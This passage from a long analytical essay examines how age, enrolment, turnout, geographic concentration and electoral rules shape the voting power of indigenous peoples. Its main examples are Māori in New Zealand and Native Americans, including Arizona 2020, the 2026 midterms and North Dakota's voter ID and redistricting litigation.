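|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 978,246 | 4,993,923 | 19.6% |
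| Aged 15 and over | 693,855 | about 4.06 million | 17.1% |
| Eligible to vote (estimate) | about 645,000 | about 3.89 million | 16.6% |
| Enrolled | 567,012 | 3,688,292 | 15.4% |
| Voted | 398,770 | 2,858,896 | 13.9% |

Age reduces Māori voting strength the most. According to Stats NZ's *People of Māori descent living in Aotearoa New Zealand*, 29.1 per cent of people of Māori descent were under 15, compared with 18.7 per cent of the whole country in Knowledge Auckland's *Auckland 2023 Census summary*. Leaving out children under 15 lowers the Māori-descent share of the population by 2.5 percentage points.

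The voting age is 18, so the number of Māori old enough to vote has to be estimated. If a fifth of Māori aged 15 to 29 were under 18, that number was about 645,000. The Electoral Commission's *2026 General Election media kit* puts enrolment in 2023 at 94.7 per cent of eligible people, which implies about 3.89 million eligible voters. The Māori share falls by only half a point at this stage, partly because the residence rules exclude many recent migrants, few of whom are Māori. New Zealand lets permanent residents vote, so few people are excluded for not being citizens. In the United States only citizens can vote in federal elections, so some people in the enlarged Native count cannot vote in them.

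Enrolment takes off another 1.2 points. On these figures about 88 per cent of eligible Māori had enrolled. The real rate may be higher, because the Electoral Commission's *2023 General Election Voter turnout statistics* count as Māori only those who declared their descent when they enrolled, and some may not have. Many Māori also enrol late. *There are more Māori on the Māori roll than ever* (Rātana, 2026) reports that just under 61,000 enrolled in the 85 days up to the 2023 election, 84 per cent of them in the last two weeks. In 2026 enrolment closed 13 days before election day.

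Lower turnout removes the last 1.4 points. In 2023, 70.3 per cent of enrolled Māori voted, against 78.8 per cent of other enrolled people. Youth explains part of this gap, because only 64.6 per cent of Māori aged 25 to 29 voted. But turnout among Māori aged 70 and over was also lower than for that age group as a whole, at 79.3 per cent against 84.9. Te Ao Māori News' *Record Māori enrolment but three in 10 still don't vote* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Riana Te Ngahue, who blames a poor understanding of politics and practical problems such as transport.

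Altogether, the Māori share of votes counted is 5.6 percentage points lower than the Māori share of the census population, a drop of more than a quarter. If enrolled Māori had voted at the same rate as everyone else, they would have cast about 48,000 more votes, enough for about two seats in a 120-seat parliament if they all went to one party.

More than half of the loss comes from age, and some of that will disappear as young Māori grow up. The 284,000 who were under 15 in 2023 will all reach voting age by 2041. The effect on the Māori share will be smaller, because other groups are growing too, largely through immigration. RNZ's *Māori ethnic population nears one million* cites official projections in which people of Māori ethnicity make up about 20 per cent of the population in 2048, compared with 17.8 per cent in the 2023 census. Higher turnout would add votes much sooner, but turnout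 among all enrolled voters fell to an estimated 74.6 per cent in 2026, according to News Wire's *NZ election turnout 74.6%, second lowest on record* (2026).

### How concentration restores weight

In the invented state described earlier, an indigenous group casts 40,000 of a million votes. If the state has 20 districts of 50,000 votes each and the group is spread evenly, it casts 4 per cent of the vote in every district and cannot elect anyone on its own. If 30,000 of its voters live in one district, they cast 60 per cent of the vote there and can elect the member. That one seat is 5 per cent of the legislature, which is more than the group's share of the vote and only one percentage point less than its share of the population.

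Māori are a large majority of young people in some places. According to Te Ao Māori News' *Māori population hit 978,246 in 2023* (2024), they make up 85 per cent of people under 25 in Ōpōtiki, a rural district in the Bay of Plenty, and 70.4 per cent in Gisborne. Such majorities matter most in local government. Auckland has far more Māori residents, 23 per cent of the national total, but they live among a much larger population.

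The same is true of American states. Just over half of the people who report only American Indian origin live in five states, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *A Look at the Largest American Indian and Alaska Native Tribes* (2023). Arizona has 12.9 per cent of them and California 9.9 per cent. Since California has more than five times as many people as Arizona, the group's share of the population is about seven times as large in Arizona as in California.

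Reservations concentrate voters too, but the census has often missed people there. USAFacts' *Native Americans and the US Census* reports that the 2010 census undercounted people on reservations by 4.88 per cent, although the national total was almost exactly right. The Census Bureau later put the 2020 undercount at 5.6 per cent. Because officials use census counts to draw districts, an undercount can reduce a reservation's voting strength.

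Electoral rules can also combine the votes of scattered voters. In New Zealand, people on the Māori roll vote in Māori electorates, which cover the whole country. In 2026 Te Pāti Māori did not campaign for the party vote and received 0.6 per cent of it (Farrar, 2026, *2026 Final Results by type*), but it won five seats, all in Māori electorates.

Concentrating votes this way has a drawback. By August 2026 almost 310,000 Māori were on the Māori roll, 54,000 more than on the general roll. Rātana notes that this leaves fewer Māori to influence the general electorates, where their votes might help left-leaning candidates in close contests. But Māori politicians do not depend on the Māori electorates alone. After the 2023 election, 33 members of parliament, or 27 per cent, were of Māori descent, according to *2023 General Election and government formation* (2023). That is nearly twice the Māori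 share of votes cast.

### Where indigenous people are the majority

Greenland shows that a group's voting strength depends heavily on the unit in which it votes. Nearly nine in ten of Greenland's 57,000 residents are Inuit, but they are about 1 per cent of the combined population of Denmark and Greenland. In 1972 about 70 per cent of Greenland's voters opposed joining the European Community. Denmark as a whole voted in favour, so Greenland joined with it the following year. Greenland gained home rule in 1979, held its own referendum in 1982, and left the Community in 1985. The number of Greenlanders had hardly changed, but they were now a majority of the electorate that made the decision.

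A 2009 Danish law widened Greenland's powers and recognised its right to become independent. Denmark still controls defence and most foreign policy. Its annual grant pays for roughly half of the Greenland government's budget, so independence would be expensive even if a majority wanted it.

Inuit in Canada obtained a similar majority by redrawing a border. In a 1993 agreement, they gave up their wider land claims in exchange for money, title to part of the land, and a promise of a new territory. That territory, Nunavut, separated from the Northwest Territories in 1999. About 85 per cent of its 37,000 people are Inuit. Any adult citizen who meets the residence rule can vote there, so Inuit control depends on their majority and could weaken if many outsiders moved in.

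Ottawa provides most of Nunavut's budget. Inuit hold only about half of territorial government jobs, although the 1993 agreement promised them a share in line with their population. Winning an election did not give enough people the training those jobs required. Nunavut has one of the 343 seats in Canada's House of Commons.

Bolivia's indigenous majority has controlled a sovereign state. In the 2001 census, 62 per cent of people aged 15 and over identified with an indigenous people. Evo Morales, an Aymara leader of the coca growers' unions, won the presidency in December 2005 with almost 54 per cent of the vote. Within months his government took control of the gas industry by decree. In 2009 voters approved a constitution that recognised indigenous self-government and led to seven reserved seats in the lower house for smaller indigenous peoples. No indigenous minority in the other settler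 states could have passed these measures alone.

A majority can take power without a partner, but it still has to stay united, and indigenous Bolivians did not always want the same things. In 2011 the government planned a road through a reserve that belonged to several lowland peoples. Coca growers, many of them Aymara or Quechua, supported the road, and police broke up a protest march against it. Morales's party later split, and in 2025 its presidential candidate received about 3 per cent of the vote. In the 2012 census only about 41 per cent of Bolivians identified as indigenous, another example of how much such figures can change without a comparable change in births.

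### Peoples outnumbered by settlers

When the Treaty of Waitangi was signed in 1840, Māori chiefs had bargaining power that did not depend on votes. There were perhaps 80,000 Māori in New Zealand and about 2,000 Europeans. Governors had too few soldiers to enforce British law outside the main settlements. Auckland's settlers bought much of their food from Māori growers, so they had good reason to maintain friendly relations with them.

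By 1858 there were about 59,000 settlers and 56,000 Māori. War broke out in 1860 over a disputed land purchase in Taranaki, and in 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato. The government confiscated more than a million hectares. By 1874 settlers outnumbered Māori by six to one, and Māori had four seats in a parliament that could change land law without their agreement.

The growing settler population made it possible to occupy the confiscated land and reduced the colony's dependence on Māori trade, but it does not explain the war by itself. Settlers wanted land, Britain had sent thousands of soldiers, and Māori still outnumbered settlers in the North Island when the fighting began. Where Māori remained in control locally, they kept some bargaining power. The Māori King movement, an alliance of tribes opposed to land sales, kept its territory in the central North Island largely closed to Europeans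 until the 1880s, and the government had to negotiate before it could build a railway through it.

Native Hawaiians lost their majority in the Hawaiian kingdom between 1884 and 1890, when their share of the population fell from about 55 per cent to about 45 per cent. Disease had reduced their numbers, and sugar planters had brought in workers, mainly from China, Japan and Portugal. In 1887 an armed militia of white residents forced King Kalākaua to accept a constitution that set a property or income requirement for electing the upper house, which was too high for most Native Hawaiians to meet. It also gave the vote to American and European residents who were not citizens, and denied it to Asians.

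A small group of mostly white businessmen and lawyers overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani in 1893, with American marines ashore in Honolulu. When their government sought annexation by the United States, more than 21,000 people, most of them Native Hawaiian, signed a petition against it in 1897. That was over half of the Native population. The treaty fell short of the two-thirds vote it needed in the Senate, so Congress annexed the islands in 1898 by a resolution that needed only simple majorities.

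The new territory dropped the property test in 1900, and most Asian immigrants could not become American citizens. Native Hawaiians were by then only about a quarter of the population but around two-thirds of registered voters. Their Home Rule Party won control of the first territorial legislature. But the governor, Sanford Dole, could veto its bills. He had led the government that replaced the queen, and the American president had appointed him.

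## Native American votes in close elections

No American state has an indigenous majority, so Native Americans can decide a statewide election only when everyone else is almost evenly divided. They have probably done so several times since 2000. The best-known case is Arizona in 2020, where Joe Biden beat Donald Trump by 10,457 votes out of nearly 3.4 million. There is good evidence that Native votes decided that result, but much weaker evidence that they changed what the government did afterwards.

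### Arizona in 2020

Cronkite News, a newsroom at Arizona State University, reported that more than 220,000 American Indians were eligible to vote in Arizona, or at least 4.4 per cent of the electorate. About 67,000 eligible voters lived in the Arizona part of the Navajo Nation, according to CBS News' *Native American voters critical to Biden's success in Arizona*.

Turnout rose in all 15 Arizona counties between 2016 and 2020, and it rose most in Apache County, where 73 per cent of the population is Native. Turnout there rose from 59 to 69 per cent, and Biden won 66 per cent of the vote, five points more than Hillary Clinton had. In the Canyon de Chelly precinct, on the Navajo Nation, turnout rose from 48 to 61 per cent and the Democratic share from 82 to 86 per cent.

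Covid-19 was one reason. It had killed more than 660 people on the Navajo Nation by then, and the Navajo president, Jonathan Nez, said relief drives had doubled as voter registration drives. On the Tohono O'odham reservation, some voters were angry that Trump was building his border wall through land they consider sacred.

County results include many non-Native voters, so precinct results are a better guide. Indigenously's *The Native Vote Is Not Code for “Navajo”* (2020), by the Laguna Pueblo journalist Jenni Monet, added up the results from reservation precincts. The last column below multiplies the ballots by 2*p* − 1, the margin formula. This counts every non-Biden vote as a vote for Trump, which slightly understates Biden's lead.

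| Precincts | Ballots | Biden's share | Biden's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navajo Nation | about 54,000 | 80% | 32,400 |
| Tohono O'odham, in Pima County | 3,085 | 88.6% | 2,400 |
| Gila River, Ak-Chin and Tohono O'odham, in Pinal County | 2,548 | 86.3% | 1,800 |
| Total | about 59,600 | | 36,600 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. If 54,000 of the 67,000 eligible Navajo voters took part, turnout was 81 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 61 per cent at Canyon de Chelly. But even at 61 per cent turnout, the Navajo Nation would have given Biden a lead of about 24,500 votes, more than twice his margin in the state.

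Indigenously also gives a total of 84,000 ballots from 70 reservation precincts, with an average of 55 per cent for Biden. As a share of the votes, that would be a lead of only 8,400, less than the statewide margin. But 55 per cent can't be his share of the votes, because it would give him 46,200, and he received about 48,000 in the precincts in the table alone.

What would have happened without these votes depends on what one imagines in their place.

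| If instead... | Change in Biden's lead | Result in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| nobody in these precincts had voted | −36,600 | Trump by about 26,100 |
| Navajo and Hopi voters had turned out as in 2016 | −10,500 | practically a tie |
| these precincts had split like the rest of the state | −37,100 | Trump by about 26,600 |

The first row leaves out Native voters in cities, whose votes nobody can track because Arizona does not record race when people register. It seems very unlikely that they cancelled out the reservation vote. If 60 per cent of the 220,000 eligible Native voters took part, about 72,000 of them voted outside the precincts in the table. Those voters would have had to back Trump by about 68 to 32 for Biden to have won without any Native votes.

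The second row is very close. The Associated Press counted about 60,000 voters on the Navajo and Hopi reservations, up from 42,500 in 2016. If the extra 17,500 votes split 80 to 20, they gave Biden a lead of 10,500, just 43 more than his margin in Arizona. If they split 79 to 21, he would have won the state by about 300 votes without them, so the figures are too rough to say whether they decided the result. The number of ballots cast statewide also rose by nearly 29 per cent over the same period. Had the Navajo and Hopi vote grown only at that rate, Biden would still have won by about 7,000. The increase in reservation turnout may therefore have been necessary for his victory only when compared with no increase at all.

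The third row is almost the same as the first because the rest of Arizona split nearly evenly, with Trump ahead by less than one percentage point.

### The 97 per cent figure

After the election, many people shared a claim that 97 per cent of Navajo voters had chosen Biden. Indigenously lists a tribal newspaper, a Native professor, a former presidential candidate and one of Bill Clinton's labor secretaries among those who promoted inflated figures, which *USA Today* later checked and corrected. The precinct results rule the claim out, since Biden's share in Navajo precincts ranged from 60 to 90 per cent, according to a *High Country News* analysis cited by CBS News.

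Biden's result in Apache County is also too low to fit. If Native people had cast 73 per cent of the county's votes and given him 97 per cent of them, those votes alone would have given him 71 per cent of the county total, but he received 66 per cent. The error would raise the Navajo contribution to his lead from 32,400 to about 50,800, although the true figure was already enough to change the result.

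Biden's lead among Native American voters was one of several that exceeded his 10,457-vote margin in Arizona. He won Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, by 45,109 votes after Trump carried it in 2016. Latinos cast about 19 per cent of the state's votes and favoured Biden by 61 to 37 in the exit poll, which implies a lead of more than 150,000 votes. Biden would have lost Arizona if any one of these leads had disappeared, and a candidate who depends on several groups in this way does not have to give any one of them everything it asks for.

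Biden also did not need Arizona. Without it he would have had 295 of his 306 electoral votes, well above the 270 required. Trump would have had to win Georgia and Wisconsin as well as Arizona just to tie. The Arizona numbers cannot support the much larger claim, which an organiser of Native turnout made to CBS News, that Native voters had put Biden in office "in many of the core states".

### Other narrow wins

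Senate elections are a better test because each one fills a seat regardless of results elsewhere. The last column of this table shows how many Native voters, splitting 80 to 20, would have produced a lead equal to the winner's margin.

| Election | Result | Margin | Native voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, Senate, 2000 | Maria Cantwell beat Slade Gorton | 2,229 | 3,700 |
| South Dakota, Senate, 2002 | Tim Johnson beat John Thune | 524 | 900 |
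| Alaska, Senate, 2010 | Lisa Murkowski beat Joe Miller | 10,252 | 17,100 |
| North Dakota, Senate, 2012 | Heidi Heitkamp beat Rick Berg | 2,936 | 4,900 |
| Alaska, House special election, August 2022 | Mary Peltola beat Sarah Palin | 5,240 | 8,700 |

South Dakota is the clearest case. Shannon County, which lies within the Pine Ridge reservation of the Oglala Lakota, was among the last to report, and Johnson took more than 90 per cent of its vote. He led there by about 2,600 votes, five times his statewide margin.

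As Washington's attorney general in the 1970s, Gorton had fought a court ruling that upheld the tribes' treaty fishing rights, and as a senator he tried to make tribes easier to sue. Tribes paid for advertising against him and also turned out to vote, so the effect of their votes is hard to separate from that of their money.

Money mattered in Alaska too. After losing the 2010 Republican primary, Murkowski ran as a write-in candidate. Alaska Native corporations, which Congress created in 1971 to hold land and money for Alaska Natives, paid for much of the outside advertising on her behalf. Her victory also shows that Native votes do not always help Democrats. Alaska Natives later helped elect Peltola, a Yup'ik Democrat, while continuing to support Murkowski.

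Heitkamp won North Dakota by so few votes that the state's reservations could have supplied her margin. The following year, the legislature tightened the state's voter identification law. She lost in 2018 by about 11 percentage points, more than the entire Native vote could have made up.

Lists like this one leave out the defeats. Senate Democratic leader Tom Daschle had strong support on South Dakota's reservations in 2004 but lost to Thune by 4,508 votes. Peltola lost her House seat in 2024 by about 2.5 percentage points.

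### Conflicting polls in 2024

Republicans have tried to win some of these votes. Myron Lizer, then the Navajo Nation's vice-president, spoke at the party's national convention in 2020, and Republicans campaigned on the reservation in 2024. Kamala Harris fell below 60 per cent in Apache County that year. Trump won Arizona by 187,382 votes, so he would have carried the state even if all of the Navajo Nation's roughly 67,000 eligible voters had backed Harris.

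It is much less clear how Native people voted nationally in 2024. In the television networks' exit poll, about 65 per cent of Native respondents chose Trump. Many news outlets repeated the figure, but Native journalists objected to it. Native respondents were only about 1 per cent of the sample, or a couple of hundred people, and the pollsters had not gone to polling places on reservations. Harris won by a very wide margin in South Dakota's Oglala Lakota County, formerly Shannon County.

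A different survey suggests the opposite. *Voters of Color, ‘Backbone’ of Democratic Midterm Sweep, Now Expect Results* (Ozturk, 2026) reports a poll in which Native voters moved six points towards the Democrats between the 2024 presidential election and the 2026 House elections. Democrats led by 16 points among Native voters in 2026, so Harris must have been ahead among them in 2024, whether the six points refer to the party's share or its lead.

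The disagreement is too large to be due to chance alone, but differences in who counts as Native could explain it. Indigenously estimates that roughly 70 per cent of Native people live in cities and towns, and there is little reason to expect them to vote as reservations do. Many people who now report Native ancestry did not do so on earlier censuses. Voting also differs widely among tribes. Robeson County, North Carolina, where many Lumbee live, has voted for Trump three times. Reservation results therefore probably overstate Democratic support among all people who call themselves Native, while an exit poll that skips reservations understates it.

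### The survey of 1,387 voters

The most detailed evidence for 2026 comes from *Native voters are issue-driven and underserved by both parties* (Sanchez and four co-authors, 2026), published on 19 November by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The paper uses a survey of 1,387 Native American and Alaska Native voters. These voters favoured Democratic candidates for Congress over Republicans by 57 per cent to 41, according to Wisevoter's *Native Voters Back Democrats 57% to 41% in 2026* (2026).

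Two polling firms, the African American Research Collaborative and BSP Research, carried out the survey. A news summary of the findings in *Brookings* (Rickert, 2026) describes the sample as nationally representative and names two Native organisations that supported the work, First Nations Development Institute and Advance Native Political Leadership. The respondents probably came from the firms' larger *2026 Midterm Election Voter Poll* (2026), which the same two organisations helped sponsor. That poll interviewed more than 10,000 people who voted, from 19 October to election day.

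That larger poll oversampled small groups, meaning that the pollsters deliberately interviewed more of their members than a simple national sample would include. If Native people cast 1 per cent of the vote, an ordinary sample of 10,000 voters would include only about 100 of them. Oversampling provides enough interviews to describe the group, and pollsters then give each of those interviews less weight when they calculate national results.

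A purely random sample of 1,387 would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points on each party's share and about 5 points on the gap between them. Weighting makes the real margin somewhat larger. A 16-point lead is too big to be due to sampling chance alone, but a sample can still have the wrong mix of people, such as too few from remote reservations.

ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) gives the networks' poll results by race for more than 79,000 respondents, but its table has no separate row for Native voters. They are included in "Other", a group that favoured Democrats by 53 to 43, so the table can't show how Native people voted.

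A 57 to 41 split gives a candidate a much smaller lead than Biden had on the Arizona reservations. With 60,000 votes, the lead is 9,600, compared with 36,000 at 80 to 20. But voters who divide this way are harder for either party to take for granted. In the Brookings survey, nearly 89 per cent of respondents said that tribal sovereignty and treaty rights had affected their choice of candidate, so a Republican who was credible on those subjects might gain support.

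### The 2026 midterms

After the November 2026 elections, a record seven citizens of Native nations will sit in the next Congress, according to *Record Native Representation in Congress Upends 'Vanishing Indian' Myth* (Mueller, 2026). Two of them, Tom Cole and Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, are Republicans. The seven make up 1.3 per cent of Congress, slightly more than the share of Americans who report only Native ancestry but less than half the share who report any.

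Peggy Flanagan, a citizen of the White Earth Nation, won Minnesota's open Senate seat. She led her opponent by 54 per cent to 43 in the election-night count (Schafer, 2026, *Peggy Flanagan makes history as first Native woman elected to U.S. Senate*). In New Mexico, Deb Haaland of Laguna Pueblo became the first Native woman to win a state governorship. She had 57 per cent of the vote when 64 per cent of precincts had reported at least some of their votes (Abourezk, Denetclaw and Huntington, 2026, *New Mexico elects first Native woman governor*).

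Neither Flanagan nor Haaland needed the Native vote to win, and most of the people who elected them were not Native. Even if Native people had cast 2 per cent of Minnesota's votes, all of them for Flanagan, they would have accounted for two points of her eleven-point lead. In New Mexico, roughly a tenth of the population is Native. If Native people had cast a tenth of the votes there and split 80 to 20 for Haaland, they would have accounted for six points of her lead of about fourteen.

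Mary Peltola's Senate victory in Alaska was closer. She beat the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, by 12,521 votes, with 144,486 to his 131,965 in the certified result (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). A Justice Department lawsuit and criminal investigations had briefly put certification in doubt (Stone, 2026, *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts*). The race had attracted federal attention partly because a second man named Dan Sullivan was on the ballot. He received fewer than 5,000 votes, too few to account for the result.

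*Alaska Native strongholds push Peltola into Senate history* (Contreras, 2026) credits Native areas with Peltola's win. About 15 per cent of Alaskans report only Native ancestry. If they cast 15 per cent of the votes, around 43,000, they would have needed to favour Peltola by about 65 to 35 to supply her whole margin. That is more lopsided than the national split in the Brookings survey, but quite likely in Alaska, where she is well known and popular in Native villages. She still got at least 100,000 votes from other voters, in a state that Trump had won by 13 points two years earlier.

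Democrats would have had a Senate majority without Alaska. Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, gives them 56 seats, including Peltola's and those of two senators who sit with the party. As in 2020, Native voters may have decided the result in a state, but control of the national government did not depend on that state.

### What the votes bought

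Haaland's earlier appointment as interior secretary is the gain people most often trace to Native votes. The department includes the Bureau of Indian Affairs and manages the land the government holds in trust for tribes. Shortly after the 2020 election, James Harvill of the turnout group VoteAmerica told CBS News that Biden "needs to reciprocate" and said he wanted Native Americans in important cabinet posts. Haaland's supporters were already urging Biden to choose her, and he nominated her in December. She became the first Native American to lead a cabinet department.

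A political debt could explain the sequence, but other explanations fit about as well. Biden had promised a diverse cabinet, and environmental groups and many Democrats in Congress wanted Haaland too. The Senate's vote to confirm her, 51 to 40 in March 2021, is somewhat better evidence of Native influence. Only four Republicans supported her, including Alaska's two senators, Murkowski and Sullivan, who had reason to dislike her opposition to oil drilling but also had many Native constituents. One would expect them to vote this way if Native voters had influence over both parties in Alaska, although the Senate would have confirmed her without their votes.

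Tribes gained more from the American Rescue Plan, the Covid-19 relief law of March 2021, but the link to votes is weaker. Congress set aside more than $31 billion for tribes and Native programmes, including $20 billion that went directly to tribal governments. No earlier law had given them so much at once. A year before, under President Trump and a Republican Senate, tribal governments had received $8 billion.

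But Congress had enlarged the whole fund, so the tribes' share hardly changed after the election that Native voters had supposedly decided. Tribes received $8 billion of the $150 billion that the 2020 law gave to state, local and tribal governments, or 5.3 per cent, and $20 billion of the $350 billion in the 2021 law, or 5.7 per cent. The Treasury distributed most of the tribes' money according to enrolment and employment, not pivotal votes. The Cherokee Nation received about $1.8 billion although it is in Oklahoma, which Trump had won by 33 points. The Navajo Nation, which is known for its swing voters, received about $2.1 billion.

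The severity of the pandemic on reservations explains the money at least as well as any electoral debt to Native voters. Native votes could have helped indirectly, by electing the Democrats who enlarged the fund, since the law passed the Senate by a single vote. But the party owed its majority to two runoff elections in Georgia, where few Native people live. Arizona's two Democratic senators had not needed the reservations to win. Kyrsten Sinema won by about 56,000 votes in 2018, and Mark Kelly won by nearly 79,000 in 2020.

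Savanna's Act, a smaller law, has a clearer connection to the close elections. Named after a murdered Spirit Lake Dakota woman from North Dakota, it requires the Justice Department to improve how police record and handle cases of missing and murdered Native people. Heitkamp introduced it in 2017 and got it through the Senate in December 2018, just after she lost her seat, but the House did not act. Murkowski took it up with a Democratic colleague, and Trump signed it in October 2020. Heitkamp and Murkowski had both won elections in which Native votes plausibly covered their margin, and both made Native issues a large part of their work.

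That doesn't prove they acted out of electoral interest. Heitkamp had worked with tribes as North Dakota's attorney general long before 2012, and other senators supported the bill without owing their seats to Native voters. Close elections more likely put sympathetic people in office than forced reluctant ones to act. The law also cost little and hardly anyone opposed it, which made it much easier to pass than a transfer of land or a large permanent budget.

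Many Native voters think they get attention instead of policy. In 2020 Franklin Sage, director of the Diné Policy Institute on the Navajo Nation, who had voted for both parties, told Cronkite News that many politicians "only come around the reservation during the election". That year Jill Biden met Navajo leaders in August, and Joe Biden's campaign began advertising to voters on tribal lands in October. Eleven days before the 2024 election, on the Gila River reservation in Arizona, Joe Biden formally apologised for the federal boarding schools that had separated Native children from their families. The apology was more than a campaign gesture, since it followed a three-year investigation that Haaland had ordered, but its timing and location also suited his party.

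In the Brookings survey, 49 per cent of Native voters said nobody had contacted them about voting in 2026. Reservations are expensive to canvass, and a campaign with limited money can usually reach more people in a suburb. Parties have a reason to make the effort in Arizona or Alaska when the race is close, but much less reason in Oklahoma, which has not voted for a Democratic presidential candidate since 1964, though it has one of the country's largest Native populations.

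## How Native American votes are diluted or blocked

The last outright bans on Native voting ended in the 1950s, but other rules have continued to weaken Native voting power. Some make it hard to cast a ballot by requiring documents or trips that are routine in a town but difficult on a reservation. District lines can also leave Native voters with little chance of electing the candidates they prefer.

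### Street addresses in North Dakota

North Dakota is the only state without voter registration. For about a decade, poll workers asked voters for identification, but those without it could sign an affidavit or have a poll worker vouch for them. In 2013, a few months after Heidi Heitkamp's narrow Senate win, the legislature abolished both alternatives. Voters now needed identification showing their current residential street address. Many people on reservations get their mail at a post office box and had never needed a street address, and some of their houses had none.

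Members of the Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa sued over North Dakota's voter identification law in 2016. Federal judge Daniel Hovland blocked the law that year and much of a revised version in April 2018. He relied on a survey which implied that 19 per cent of eligible Native voters, about 5,000 people, lacked valid identification, compared with under 12 per cent of other eligible voters. But because Native people are a small minority, about 65,000 of the 70,000 people without valid identification were not Native.

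The state defended the address rule as a way to prevent fraud. Without a voter register, officials had little else to show that a voter lived in the precinct. Hovland found that voter fraud in North Dakota had been almost nonexistent. The Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, gave the state's concern more weight because people with a mailing address in another precinct might vote in the wrong place. It let the rule take effect in September 2018, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene. In 2019 the Eighth Circuit overturned Hovland's order, reasoning that a burden on some voters did not justify blocking the rule statewide.

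With only weeks to prepare for the 2018 election, the tribes assigned addresses and issued more than 2,000 free identity cards. In Sioux County, on the Standing Rock reservation, about twice as many people voted as in the 2014 midterm, while the statewide total rose by about 30 per cent. Anger at the rule probably led some people to vote, although the rule may have kept others from voting. Heitkamp lost that year by too many votes for the rule to have caused her defeat. In 2020 the state settled with two tribes and agreed to let voters without an address mark their home on a map.

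Research on identification laws in general has found small effects. Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons (2021), in *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, followed voters across the country from 2008 to 2018 and compared states that adopted strict laws with states that did not. They found no significant fall in turnout, overall or among racial minorities. This is good evidence against the largest claims about these laws, but a national average is weak evidence about the effect of requiring a street address in places where houses have none.

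### Carrying other people's ballots

Voting by post is less useful to people who live far from a polling place if they also have poor mail service. In rural Arizona, 18 per cent of Native voters had mail delivered to their homes, compared with 86 per cent of white voters, according to figures that Justice Elena Kagan cited in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021). Some had to travel up to two hours to reach a mailbox. Neighbours and campaign workers therefore often carried ballots for them.

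In 2016, Arizona made it a felony to collect another person's early ballot unless the collector was a relative, household member or caregiver. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Brnovich* by six votes to three. The majority objected that the challengers had witnesses but no statistics on how many minority voters relied on collectors. It also held that a state could act to prevent fraud before finding any in the state. Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought the figures on mail delivery were enough evidence.

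Montana voters approved a milder law in 2018 that let a person carry at most six ballots, and only for people they knew or cared for. A state judge struck it down in 2020 because it burdened Native voters most. The legislature banned paid ballot collection in 2021, and the state supreme court struck down that ban in 2024. Both rulings rested on the state constitution, so a federal defeat like the one in *Brnovich* does not rule out a win in state court.

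### Distance and slow mail

In 2016, members of the Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe in Nevada had to travel about 96 miles round trip to vote early in person. Their tribe and the Walker River Paiute Tribe sued, and a federal judge ordered the counties to open early voting sites on both reservations.

The best estimates of how distance affects turnout come from much shorter journeys. Cantoni (2020), in *A Precinct Too Far*, compared homes on opposite sides of precinct boundaries in nine towns and cities in Massachusetts and Minnesota. These neighbours are similar, but one may have to travel further to vote. An extra quarter of a mile reduced the number of ballots cast by 2 to 5 per cent, and outside presidential elections the effect was three times as large in areas with many minority residents. These results can't simply be scaled up to the 48 miles each way in Nevada, because people on reservations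 are used to driving long distances, but it would be surprising if that journey did not reduce turnout too.

For a 2020 lawsuit, the political scientist Jean Schroedel timed letters mailed to county election offices in Arizona. A letter from Scottsdale, a wealthy suburb of Phoenix, arrived in under a day, but some from the Navajo Nation took up to ten days. Arizona does not count ballots that arrive after election day, so a Navajo voter may have to mail a ballot more than a week before a Scottsdale voter does. The test did not measure the effect on turnout. The courts denied the Navajo plaintiffs' request for extra time.

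### Packing and cracking

Vote dilution means drawing districts or choosing election rules so that a group's votes elect fewer representatives than expected for its size. Mapmakers can pack a group into one district, where most of its votes are surplus, or split ("crack") it among several districts, where it is always outvoted. Suppose there are three districts of 10,000 voters each, 12,000 of the 30,000 voters are Native, and Native and other voters always prefer different candidates.

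| Map | Native voters in each district | Seats Native voters can win |
|---|---|---|
| Two Native majorities | 6,000, 6,000 and 0 | 2 |
| Packed | 9,000, 1,500 and 1,500 | 1 |
| Cracked | 4,000, 4,000 and 4,000 | 0 |

North Dakota's 2021 legislative map diluted Native votes by concentrating some Native voters in one subdistrict and splitting up others, according to the Native American Rights Fund's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File First Amended Complaint* (2026). The fund represents the Turtle Mountain Band and the Spirit Lake Tribe in their suit against the map. Each of the state's 47 districts normally elects one senator and two representatives, but the legislature divided District 9, which contains the Turtle Mountain reservation, into two subdistricts with one representative each. It put the reservation in 9A, which had more Native voters than were needed to win. It put nearby tribal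 members in 9B and the Spirit Lake reservation in District 15, where white voters predominated. The Native share of adults in District 9 as a whole fell by 20 percentage points, which also weakened Native voters' hold on its Senate seat.

The state says the same map helps the tribe. According to the North Dakota Secretary of State's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Secretary Howe's Motion for Judgment* (2026), the Turtle Mountain area no longer had enough people for its own district after the 2020 census. Canada lies to the north, so the legislature extended the district east and created a subdistrict in which the reservation could still elect a representative. The state calls the tribes' alternative, which joins the two reservations by a corridor of land, "elongated" and "dumbbell-shaped".

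### Section 2 and the tribes' suit

The tribes sued under section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which bans any voting rule that "results in" a denial or abridgement of the right to vote on account of race. Congress added that wording in 1982 so challengers would not have to prove officials meant to discriminate. In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court set three conditions for a challenge to district lines. The minority must be large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, it must vote together, and the majority must vote as a bloc that usually defeats the minority's preferred candidates. A court then considers wider circumstances, such as past discrimination.

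Judge Peter Welte found after a trial in 2023 that the tribes had met this test. The Native American Rights Fund's *Tribes Forced to Re-argue their Successful Challenge of Discriminatory Map* (2026) quotes him as saying that Native people held two House seats and no Senate seats under the state's map, and would hold three House seats and one Senate seat under either of the tribes' plans. Welte imposed one of those plans in January 2024. That November, voters in the new District 9 elected three tribal members, according to the Native American Rights Fund (2025). One of them, Collette Brown of Spirit Lake, was a plaintiff in the case.

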